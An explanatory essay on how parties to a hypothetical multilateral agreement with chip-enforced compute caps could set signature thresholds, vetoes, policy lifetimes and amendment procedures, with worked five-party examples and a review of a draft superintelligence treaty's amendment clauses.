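# Decision rules for amending hardware-enforced terms of a multilateral AI agreement

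## What it means to amend a rule that chips enforce

Under a multilateral AI agreement with hardware-enforced terms, several states would accept limits on AI computing, and the chips themselves would apply those limits. No such agreement exists, but engineers and policy researchers have worked out in some detail how one might operate. Like every treaty, it would have to settle who may change the terms and how many parties must agree. It might require all of them, a large majority, or a majority that includes certain named states. The choice affects how easily the parties can revise the limits as AI changes, and how far each party can rely on limits that another wants removed.

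The limits take the form of an on-chip policy, the set of rules that a chip enforces on the computations it runs (some authors call it a ruleset). The most developed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret keys inside and can also wreck the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software, can hold a policy. A simple one is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model.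 The paper leaves open who may update the policy, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a "quorum of states".

A treaty clause restrains a state only if the state complies. A government that wants to train a model above an agreed cap can order the training run, and although other governments may protest, impose sanctions or respond in kind, the run goes ahead. If chips enforce the cap, they block the run until they accept an authorised update, which no government can issue alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, distinguishes agreements in which chips only supply evidence of how their owners use them, leaving the other parties to punish violations, from agreements in which chips block the forbidden computation. A party to the second kind can leave only slowly, by making chips without the mechanism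 if it has the factories, and the others would have time to react.

All this holds only for chips that carry the mechanism, and only while the mechanism resists attack. The amendment rule matters as much for responding to cheating as for keeping the terms up to date. The same study considers a state that secretly learns to break the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign any further change. It would escape a cap that still bound everyone else. In an ordinary treaty, the other parties could drop the cap as soon as they found out. If changes to the chip-enforced cap need every signature, they would need the cheater's signature to do so.

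### Agreeing, ratifying and putting into effect

Amending a treaty generally takes three separate steps. First, negotiators agree on the text. Each state then consents to be bound by it, usually through ratification, which often requires the legislature's approval. Finally, each state puts the change into effect by passing laws, instructing regulators or dismantling equipment. Years can pass between these steps, and a state can stop partway. An amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it, so a majority at a conference cannot impose new duties on the minority. Some treaties allow exceptions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for example, lets its parties adjust existing controls for everyone without ratification.

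A chip checks only the signatures on an update. Suppose an update that sets a new cap becomes valid once four of five governments have signed it. The fourth signature concludes the agreement and also puts the cap into effect on every chip that installs the update, including chips in the fifth country, whose parliament may never have debated it. The cap then applies to those chips whether or not the country is legally bound by it.

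The reverse mismatch is also possible, where the law changes but the chips do not. If the design requires all five governments' keys, all five might ratify an amendment and one might then decline to use its key. When a state ratifies an ordinary amendment but fails to carry it out, it alone is in breach and the others go ahead, whereas here its inaction stops the change for everyone.

The technology does not require the three acts to be combined. The agreement could bar each government from signing until its legislature has approved, or an update could carry a start date some months away so that legislatures have time to object. Either option would restore some of the old separation between the acts, but also some of the old delay.

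### Why revision and reliance pull against each other

Revisability here means how quickly and reliably the parties can change the terms when facts or preferences change. Credibility means how confident they can be that the terms will stay in force when some party would gain from changing them.

A fixed cap on training compute can become both too strict for harmless work and too lax for dangerous work, which is a strong reason to make it revisable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months and has grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. At that rate, a cap set above every existing model soon restricts ordinary work. The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and some researchers already want that figure raised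 to 10²⁶. Meanwhile, algorithms improve each year, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, and a cap that used to exclude dangerous models may stop excluding them.

A state that halts a training programme does so in exchange for restraint by others, and it needs that restraint to last. If a bare majority can lift the cap next month, the state can rely on that restraint for only a month. But any procedure that lets a group of states correct a mistake quickly also lets the same group undo a commitment quickly, and no signature check can distinguish the two. Credibility and quick correction do not always conflict, since the parties will also lose trust in a cap that nobody can repair once it no longer fits the technology.

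A government deciding whether to join needs to know separately how hard it is to loosen the terms (raise the cap) and how hard it is to tighten them (lower it). Cautious states depend on loosening being difficult, while states that have paid for large data centres depend on tightening being difficult. If every approver (a state or bloc whose signature counts) must sign, the most risk-tolerant one decides whether a new restriction is added, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out. By the same reasoning, the most cautious one decides whether an old restriction is removed. The paper also considers a ratchet, a policy that later updates can only make more permissive. A ratchet would protect users from abusive new rules, but it would prevent the parties from adding a restriction when evidence of a danger grew stronger.

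Wrongly loosening a rule is harder to undo than wrongly tightening it. The parties can reverse a needless tightening, though they can't recover the lost time. But a model trained under a raised cap still exists after the cap is lowered again, and if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, nobody can recall them. This is a reason to make loosening harder than tightening, unless a delay in loosening would hold back something the parties badly need, such as better defences.

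Tightening a cap has its own practical difficulty, because smaller clusters of chips are then enough for a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines where enforcement fails as that amount shrinks. Chips already inside the control regime pose no special problem, because the regime monitors each one individually, although costs rise as more actors become able to violate the agreement. Detection of hidden facilities fails first. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Even if a vote to lower the cap took effect immediately on every chip that enforces it, the parties could be less sure than before about chips outside the regime.

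### Five parties and one cap

An example with invented numbers makes the decision rules concrete. Five parties, A, B, C, D and E, have chips that enforce a cap of 10²⁶ operations on any one training run. A worries most about the risks of AI and E worries least. Two proposals come up, in different years and after different news, each starting from the cap of 10²⁶:

- After a serious accident, one party proposes to lower the cap to 10²⁵. A, B, C and D are in favour and E is against.
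- After progress in safety methods, one party proposes to raise the cap to 10²⁷. C, D and E are in favour and A and B are against.

Unanimity requires the agreement of every party. A qualified majority requires a set share of the parties, more than half but less than all. If there are five parties and the share is two thirds, four must agree, because the number is rounded up. A veto is one party's power to stop a change that enough others support. Under unanimity every party has a veto, but an agreement can also give one only to named states. A blocking coalition is any group large enough to stop a change by withholding consent.

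| Rule | Lower the cap (A, B, C, D for) | Raise the cap (C, D, E for) | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Any one party |
| Two thirds (four of five) | Passes | Fails | Any two parties |
| Simple majority (three of five) | Passes | Passes | Any three parties |
| Simple majority, with a veto for E | Fails | Passes | E, or any three others |
| Simple majority, with a veto for A | Passes | Fails | A, or any three others |

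Unanimity gives the most protection against changes in either direction, since E can block a lower cap and either A or B can block a higher one. It also lets one state stop a response to an accident that the other four want, as the first column shows. The two-thirds rule passes only the lower cap here, but that result depends on how the votes fell, and the higher cap would pass too if B supported it. A veto for a single named state does favour one direction, which depends entirely on the state that holds it. The parties could also favour lower caps by requiring three signatures to lower the cap and five to raise it. The first proposal would then pass and the second would fail, but E might well refuse to join on those terms.

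The effect of a failed amendment depends on the default outcome, meaning what applies if the parties agree on nothing. If the old policy continues, E's veto protects the status quo, so E can refuse the lower cap and keep the cap of 10²⁶ without losing anything. Suppose instead that the policy lapses at the end of the year unless all five parties renew or replace it. When an ordinary treaty lapses, its parties are free, but in the main flexHEG design a lapse makes the chips lock down or revert to a restrictive baseline policy. By refusing to renew, E would shut its own data centres along with everyone else's, so it has a reason to bargain. The other four also have a reason to bargain, and the party that can best do without its chips gains the most leverage.

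### How things stand

Governments have not agreed to anything close to this. In September 2026 the United States and China decided to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither step caps computing. The US Congress has been negotiating a Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence bill. The text that a House committee passed in March would require some mechanism to reveal whether anyone had diverted exported AI chips, and periodic on-site audits could suffice (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With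 the Chip Security Act*). The act would be a national law about where chips are, and Congress could amend it without asking any other state.

The hardware is no further along. Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by function: seven monitor how people use compute, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce limits. It rates each on a four-point scale tied to technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale engineers use to grade technology from concept to working system. Some mechanisms get two ratings because they come in an easier and a harder version.

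| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud providers' records |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | On-chip metering of compute, hardware off-switches, flexHEG verification |
| Speculative | 1 | Multiparty cryptographic control |

The mechanisms that a multilateral treaty would need most are mainly in the lower two rows. Physical inspection is an exception because it suits a treaty and is ready now, but inspectors cannot make a chip refuse a computation. Ansari expects the most critical mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and secret or proprietary work may be further ahead. Earlier estimates were more optimistic. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought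 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and retrofit it to existing chips. About seventeen months later, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack.

Research since April has dealt mostly with detection. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the technical measures in eight proposed agreements but do not address institutional design. The methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. Export controls could still serve as a trial run for monitoring a later agreement.

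Multiparty cryptographic control, the lowest-rated entry in Ansari's survey, is the closest to an amendment rule. It would let a large training run start only after several parties had signed for it. No prototype exists. Using it to change a policy would be less demanding, because the parties would sign occasionally instead of before every run, so a slow signing process would do less harm. The other problems Ansari lists apply equally to policy changes: how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what should happen when one of them does not respond.

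## How a chip would check that a change is authorised

Phones and laptops usually install new firmware only if it carries their manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, which is a secret number. The device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. A flexHEG chip would use the same method, with several governments signing instead of the manufacturer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering part of the flexHEG study, gives the procedure in short pseudocode.

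The guarantee processor stores the public keys of n authorised approvers and the number k of signatures that an update needs. Each update arrives with a list of signatures, labelled with their signers. The processor then works through these steps:

1. Compute a hash of the update, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file.
2. Take the next signature on the list. Skip it if the signer is not an authorised approver, or if the count already includes that approver.
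3. Check the signature against the hash, using the approver's public key. If it is valid, add the approver to the count.
4. Accept the update once the count reaches k. Reject it if the list ends first.

The check only counts consents. It has no vote against and no deadline, so objecting has the same effect as never replying. The pseudocode also has no step for withdrawing a signature. If A signs in January and its newly elected government repudiates the change in March, A's signature still counts when the others sign in April. To keep the right to change their minds, governments could have the chips reject signatures older than, say, a month, or could withhold their signatures until everyone is ready to exchange them.

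Each signature covers one exact file, so signatures on a draft can't be carried over to an altered version. A government still has to work out what the file does before signing it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the interim report that preceded the study, calls for the source code to be public so that chip owners can compile the firmware themselves. Governments could do the same and compare hashes before signing.

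A four-of-five approval rule reflects who actually holds power only if there is no other way to authorise a change. Chip designers normally sign the firmware for their own products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as a problem for international use, one that probably calls for a secure way to revoke the designer's key. If the key still worked, the designer's home government might be able to compel its use and bypass the other approvers. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of deployed AI agents, states that whoever holds the signing key that the hardware trusts is the governing authority.

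An attacker may also get past the check without any key. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which someone disturbs a device's power supply just as it verifies a signature. An unprotected device can then accept unsigned firmware. They also recommend signature schemes that quantum computers cannot break, because a forger who could work out private keys from public ones could cast every vote.

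### Different thresholds for different changes

The number k can differ between updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a parameter file within a set range. In the example of five parties and a cap of 10²⁶ operations, any three might be allowed to move the cap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, with four signatures required for anything else. Both proposals in that example would then pass, the lower cap with four signatures and the higher with three. Cautious states would therefore bargain hardest over the top of the range, because they give up their power to block changes within it.

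*Resourced Authority* describes a related arrangement with two layers. A signed licence sets a compute budget and an expiry date, and a layer on the chip sets a maximum budget that no licence can exceed. The licence authority can adjust the budget freely up to that maximum.

A rule that requires more signatures to raise the cap than to lower it would be easy to build, since the guarantee processor only has to compare the old cap with the new one. Most other policies can't be ranked so simply from looser to stricter. An update that replaces the cap with a compulsory safety test might be stricter for one developer and looser for another, so the processor could not determine which signature threshold to apply. The parties could list such changes in advance and assign a threshold to each kind, or require the highest threshold for every non-numerical change.

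An update can change the check itself. The interim report would let each update change the list of approvers and the number of votes needed for the next one, and Petrie and Aarne keep that option. Suppose any four of the five parties can authorise any update. A, B, C and D could sign one that deletes E's key, and then decide everything without E. A less obvious way to sideline a party is to lower k, the number of votes required. C, D and E cannot raise the cap under a four-of-five rule, but if they persuade B to accept a three-of-five rule to speed up decisions, they can later raise the cap over B's objection.

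A party's protection is therefore limited by how many approvers must agree to change the threshold k itself. Requiring unanimity to change k or the list of approvers closes both routes, but it also lets a state caught cheating block the removal of its own key by refusing to sign the update. The interim report left open research questions about the consequences of changing who may vote and about how to handle stolen keys, deleted keys and faulty updates.

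### Getting the new policy onto the chips

An authorised update still has to be installed. If the chips only report on how their owners use them, Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary installation sufficient, because each report shows which policy the chip is running. But if the chips have to enforce the latest policy, an owner can avoid a lower cap by not installing the update. Petrie explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that sending an "off" command would not solve this, because no signal reliably reaches a shielded chip in an unknown place. Designers therefore make the chip stop working unless it keeps receiving permission.

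In Petrie and Aarne's version, the permission is a licence that specifies a minimum policy version. The guarantee processor blocks the AI chip if the installed policy is older than that version, or if too much time has passed since the last licence. The processor needs a trustworthy clock to measure that time. It could count operating cycles instead, but an owner might then leave chips idle to save up permitted time. Owners can deliver licences by any route, including to sites with no internet connection.

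The length of the licence determines how long an owner can ignore a new policy. If a data centre loads a three-month licence on 28 February and the parties authorise a lower cap on 1 March, the centre can work under the old cap until the end of May. Shorter licences shorten that delay but burden operators and leave less time to recover from a fault. Petrie suggests periods of days, long enough to restore a broken connection. Expiry need not stop a chip completely. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which chips without a current licence fall back to 1% of their performance.

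Signing licences has its own k-of-n rule. Petrie and colleagues, in the 2025 overview of flexHEGs, mention licences signed by any one of a set of governments, by a majority or by all of them. If every government must sign, any one of them can disable somebody's chips by refusing, whereas if one signature is enough, they must all refuse. Requiring only one signature protects owners, but it could undermine the minimum version number. A government able to issue licences alone could keep naming an old version as the minimum, and the chips it favours would never have to adopt the lower cap.

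### A veto for every approver

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts these parts together in an appendix. It starts from a configuration that it considers simple and probably workable:

- Every approver must sign each new policy. The approvers are a small set of major states or blocs, and the manufacturer sets their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly.
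- Each policy states its own lifetime, three months in the paper's example. When the lifetime ends, chips lock down unless their owners have installed a newer policy.
- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current policy.

The paper's main reason for requiring every signature is to protect against abuse. A rule about AI chips can easily serve one group's political aims, but if all the approvers must consent, the rules that pass will reflect real agreement about a danger. A larger and more varied set of approvers strengthens this protection. It also slows every decision and makes it more likely that one member tolerates much more risk than the rest, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes quickly.

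Keeping the set of approvers small also has a drawback, because smaller states may see little reason to cooperate with rules they cannot influence. The paper suggests that a bloc of such states could act as one approver. The bloc would need its own rule for deciding when to use its key, so its members would face the same choice between unanimity and majority.

Unanimity would apply to repairs as well as policy, because the basic configuration does not distinguish firmware updates from rule changes. An approver could therefore delay a security fix until it won a concession on something else. Separate thresholds like those Petrie and Aarne propose could prevent this, provided the parties can agree on which updates are only repairs.

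The main alternative is to require k of n votes for an update. States could hold different numbers of votes, and the paper also mentions possible votes for a few multinational companies with enough bargaining power. Its objection is that the other voters could combine against a major state that cannot block them. They might slow down a type of chip or model used mostly by that state, out of political hostility or to force a leading developer to share its technology. No mechanism can guarantee that rules are neutral between states. Major states would therefore insist on enough votes to block updates, which would in practice make them approvers again.

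The same power to overrule a single state is also the argument for supermajorities, because if one country were gaining a dangerous lead, the others could restrain it without its permission. According to the paper, states might accept such a rule if they were uncertain enough about which of them would gain that lead. Such uncertainty is easiest to imagine early on. A government that already leads in AI, or expects to, has little reason to give up its veto.

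### How many votes it takes to block

A major state that gives up a formal veto needs to know how many votes would replace it. Suppose that there are n votes in total and that a state or group withholds b of them. The remaining n − b votes can pass an update if they number at least k. To block it, the group must bring the remainder below k:

n − b < k, so b > n − k, and the smallest whole number that works is b = n − k + 1.

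*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number of votes needed to block an update as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number required to pass it. This is one vote too few. If an update requires seven of ten votes and a state withholds three, the other seven can still pass it, so the state needs four votes to block it. A government that relied on the published formula and negotiated for three votes would not have a veto.

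Lost and stolen keys follow the same arithmetic. A lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal, while a thief with k keys can authorise anything. For five parties with one key each, the numbers are:

| Signatures required | Refusals or lost keys that stop every change | Stolen keys that pass a forged change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so changing k to make forgery harder makes paralysis easier by the same amount. Petrie recommends quorum signing to protect against theft, and several encrypted backups in different places to protect against loss. Backups let the parties choose a high k with less fear of losing keys by accident, although each copy is another one a thief could find. They don't help if an approver still has its key but refuses to use it.

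Unequal votes can make one party an approver without naming it as such. If E has two votes, A, B, C and D have one each, and a change needs five of the six votes, then blocking takes 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 votes. E can therefore block any change alone, while each of the others needs a partner. In the earlier example, the proposal to lower the cap gets four votes and fails because E refuses. The proposal to raise it also gets four votes, from C, D and E, and fails because A and B both object. If the parties later admitted a sixth state with one vote and left E's votes and the threshold unchanged, blocking would take three votes and E would lose its veto.

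### Letting a policy run out

Limiting how long each firmware version lasts forces owners to update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the earliest versions might last one month, so that the parties can correct bugs quickly. Lifetimes could lengthen as the firmware matures and shorten again if AI development speeds up. As an alternative to forced expiry, the paper considers requiring owners to prove which policy they run, under threat of retaliation. Owners might then prove that they had installed the new policy and secretly return to the old one. Chips can prevent this with rollback protection, which makes them refuse any version older than the latest they have installed. But rollback protection gives an advantage to a state that delays installing a stricter policy, because once every other state has installed it, only that state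 can still break the new rules.

If negotiations fail and the current policy expires without an extension, every chip locks down, so any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly broken the restrictions on its own chips could even disable everyone else's by refusing to sign, while its own kept running. The paper therefore proposes letting some of the approvers extend the current policy.

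Call the number of signatures required for an extension m. With three approvers, whose unanimous consent a new policy needs, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to extend (m) | Refusals that shut the chips down | Approvers who can prolong the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Any one |
| 2 | 2 | Any two |
| 3 | 1 | Only all three |

Here too, it takes n − m + 1 refusals to cause a shutdown. With three approvers and m = 3, any one of them can shut down the industry. At m = 2, two approvers can threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third, which the paper counts as a weakness of majority extension in a small group. It adds that some people might welcome this leverage if a group used it to win a fairer distribution of benefits or a higher standard of safety. At m = 1, no approver can threaten the others with a shutdown, but any approver can keep an outdated policy in force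 indefinitely.

The rule for extending a policy can matter as much as the rule for adopting a new one. If a new policy needs all five signatures, E can block the proposal to lower the cap after an accident, even though A, B, C and D support it. If an extension needs only one signature, E can also keep the current cap of 10²⁶ in force indefinitely by renewing it every three months. If an extension needs three, E needs two of the others to sign, and any three of them can refuse and let every chip lock down, including their own. E can then still block the lower cap, but it can't be sure of keeping the current one.

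A and B refuse the proposal to raise the cap. But they need one signature from C, D or E to extend the old policy, so those three could also threaten a shutdown by all refusing to sign. Because C, D and E want to compute more, they would probably suffer more from a shutdown than A and B would.

A low m also invites a particular kind of cheating. All the approvers sign a stricter policy, and then one of them quietly signs an extension of the old policy for chips in its own data centres. Those chips would have no means of detecting that a newer policy exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists three remedies, all imperfect:

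- Raise m, so that the cheat needs accomplices. In a small group this makes hostage-taking easier.
- Have chips prove remotely which version they run, with rollback protection. A government could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret site.
- Keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that two conflicting extensions cannot both exist. The paper leaves the details to further research.

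The numbering scheme has to deal with a difficulty that Petrie and Aarne raise. A signature is enough to prove that a government signed an update, but proving that it did not sign one probably takes evidence from every device that contains its key. Backup copies of the key protect against loss but make this proof harder, because the other parties must account for each copy.

The paper also gives an argument for leaving the problem unsolved. If any approver can halt the industry by letting the policy lapse, AI development continues only with the consent of all the major parties. One could see this as a justified requirement, given what such development might mean for humanity as a whole. According to the paper, the idea is more practical if the veto covers only chips for research and development, while chips that run finished models fall under permanent rules that prevent their use for research.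 Otherwise a dispute over new models could also disable critical systems that depend on existing ones.

That division may be hard to maintain. Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs, and Ansari's survey lists this shift of computation from training to deployment among the known loopholes in compute thresholds. A rule that left deployment chips largely unrestricted would still allow this during a freeze.

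### Limits on what later updates can do

Expiry does less harm if chips revert to a baseline policy that no later update can remove, instead of locking down. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights for computing. It might allow any computation on a cluster small enough to be harmless, if the chips can confirm the cluster's size and that its links to the outside have limited bandwidth. It might also allow workloads that some authority has signed as safe, such as running a well-tested model with its safeguards in place.

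A generous baseline might make extensions unnecessary. It could also make it easier for a state to accept a k-of-n rule without a veto, because the state could let its chips fall back to the baseline if it disliked a new policy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that this fallback would probably not satisfy major states, which would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The protection matters most to ordinary users and to countries that mainly run models developed elsewhere.

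A baseline is also difficult to engineer, and according to the paper, early flexHEGs will probably not include one. Nobody could force owners to repair a flaw in a policy that they have a permanent right to use. Petrie and Aarne add that the baseline's level is hard to choose, since a high one leaves little to govern and a low one protects almost nobody. A limit on cluster size also relies on large training runs needing fast connections between chips, but Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Permanently approving particular models is also risky, because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. If individual states could grant themselves such approvals, they could undermine the common policy.

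Parties that fear a future majority might prefer to restrict the content of later updates directly. A rule about future rules could forbid, for instance, any update that makes chips report back to an authority. If it worked, states could accept a k-of-n vote more readily, since even a hostile majority could do only limited damage. Such a rule would need a formal language for writing policies and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can ever change. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for early versions of the technology. The designers would have to make that layer perfect at the first attempt and define ideas such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a processor to test. A ban on rules that favour particular states would be even harder to express. The overview also notes a political obstacle, since the people with the power to set the rules may not want to limit their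 own power.

The ratchet, under which policies can only become more permissive, is the easiest of these limits to build. The parties need only leave updating voluntary, because owners will then install an update only if it benefits them. Loosening the cap therefore takes k signatures, while tightening it also takes the consent of each owner whose chips the new cap would restrict. In the five-party example, the four supporters of the lower cap could authorise it under a four-of-five rule, but E's data centres could run without the update indefinitely.

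A ratchet could suit a situation in which a serious incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes new chips that would start out blocking everything above a moderate compute threshold, with exceptions added one by one. Operators would first install them in data centres that run approved models. Research would pause, then move gradually to the new chips as the rules loosened. But a ratchet would not let the parties lower the threshold as algorithms improved, or force owners to install a fix if the first version blocked too little.

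Some pressure to update is possible without force. The interim report suggests that up-to-date chips could be set not to work with outdated ones, or not to send them frontier models. Owners would then have an incentive to accept a stricter policy to stay connected to everyone else. The report leaves open whether this incentive would be strong enough. It would be weakest for a state with enough chips and good models of its own.

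### From enforced rules to verified commitments

The flexHEG designers were at first more confident in enforcement than they were later. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* called for chips that check compliance with rules from a multilateral decision-making process, with firmware renewed by periodic broadcast updates that several parties sign. There was to be no technically viable way to bypass the check without destroying the device, so the parties would need no chip registries or human inspections. The designers hoped for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report of the same month described the update process in more detail, with a k-of-n quorum, a compulsory update about every three months and a permanent baseline to prevent abuse.

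By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, technically or politically, at least for the first versions. Chips cannot detect a user's intentions, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough to test them automatically. Governments also could not justify complete trust in an enclosure and an update process that had never been widely used, so they would want occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a list of the chips' owners and locations, which would remove much of the privacy that the original design promised. States might also see binding international rules inside their chips as a violation of sovereignty.

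Enforcement could also make an agreement less stable, because a state that secretly breaks the restrictions on its own chips gains a longer lead than it would under verification with prompt detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that enforcement would be the more stable choice if even a brief violation could do catastrophic damage or bring decisive power, but in 2025 it judged this implausible.

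Petrie and colleagues therefore judged that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea was to use flexHEGs for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to have no mechanism for forced updates. A binding commitment is a policy that owners impose on their own chips for a fixed period. Owners cannot revoke it early, and other parties can verify that it is in place. The parties could promise to renew their commitments some time before they expire, so that a failure to renew would give warning of a lapse. Chips cannot easily make one party's commitment conditional on another's, so the parties might take turns committing a fraction of their chips at a time.

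This choice largely removes the voting rule from the hardware. After the accident in the five-party example, A, B, C and D could commit their chips to a cap of 10²⁵ for a year. E could not stop them, but they could not lower E's cap either, and could verify that it stayed at 10²⁶. If C and D changed their minds, they could return to the higher cap when the year ended, without anyone's signature. Each party could rely on the others' restraint only until their commitments expired. The parties might still want a rule for amending the text of their agreement, but a state could no longer freeze the terms on another state's chips by refusing to sign.

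## Amendment clauses in draft AI agreements

An agreement has to settle whose signatures a chip counts and what a government must do before giving one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of a treaty in fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

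The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

### How the limits move

Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy. The Council makes all proactive decisions by consensus, so existing policy stays in place if its members disagree. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Council-appointed Director-General, does the daily work. It may change thresholds and other technical definitions, but any one Council member can veto its decisions.

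The Director-General can also act alone if waiting would create a security risk. An emergency order can change the training thresholds, the size at which owners must declare a cluster, or the boundaries of forbidden research. It takes effect at once and lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Amendments to the articles themselves take effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus, and no other party has to ratify them. Every three years, the Council must call a conference of all parties to review how the agreement is working.

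| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States or China objects |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the articles | Council, by consensus | The amendment fails |
| Change a threshold | Technical Body, subject to veto | The change fails |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | Director-General alone | The change lapses after 30 days at the latest |
| Exempt a safe use from the ban | Technical Body, subject to veto | The exemption fails |
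| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site | The run does not start |

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it cites as a precedent, the draft separates technical changes from amendments. But the same two vetoes can still block a technical change. The easier procedure saves time mainly because the Technical Body can act without first getting the Council to agree on a text.

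### What consensus protects

According to Scher and colleagues, the agreement can resist short-term pressure to relax the thresholds because relaxing them requires consensus in the Council. This is true if only one government is under pressure. If American companies persuaded Washington to seek a limit of 10²⁵, for example, Beijing could refuse. But a recession or a promising medical use might tempt both governments at once, and then no other party could stop them. A larger Council would give more protection against this.

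Requiring consensus makes the thresholds just as hard to tighten as to loosen. Of the five parties in the earlier example, A worries most about the risks of AI and E least. Suppose these two are the Council members. The Technical Body tests a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the legal maximum, and finds that it can do much of an AI researcher's job. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³. A, B, C and D want to keep the lower limit, but E refuses, so on 31 March it goes back to 10²⁴.

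The emergency order may not last even those 30 days. The draft lets each Council member veto the Technical Body's decisions and doesn't specify that an emergency order suspends this veto, so E might try to cancel the order on 2 March. It also doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on 31 March. If so, and if E's veto did not apply, monthly orders could keep the lower limit in force.

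A would still have some protection, because every run above 10²² operations needs written approval from the inspectors of both Council members. A's inspectors could reject each run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ even after the general ban on them had lapsed. They could not reject runs below 10²², so if the emergency order had extended monitoring down to 10²¹ operations, its lapse would leave runs between 10²¹ and 10²² with no oversight.

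A member that wants looser limits may get them by refusing every change, because a fixed limit on computation permits more capable AI as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 over the three years between review conferences, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵. The draft restricts research on better algorithms to slow this down, but its commentary expects that some progress may continue, which would still weaken an unchanged limit a little each year.

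The emergency power could also loosen the limits, because the draft doesn't restrict it to tightening. For example, a Director-General might raise the threshold so that the parties could train a defensive model quickly. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, so 10,000 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days, some 25 times the normal limit. The parties would still have the model after the higher threshold lapsed. Here too, the inspectors of the two Council members could refuse to let the run start, but the other parties could not.

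The same rule makes it hard to act against a Council member that cheats. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs consensus in the Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by leaving enforcement outside the Council's control. Both governments run their own intelligence efforts, and any party with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes, which the Council reviews only afterwards.

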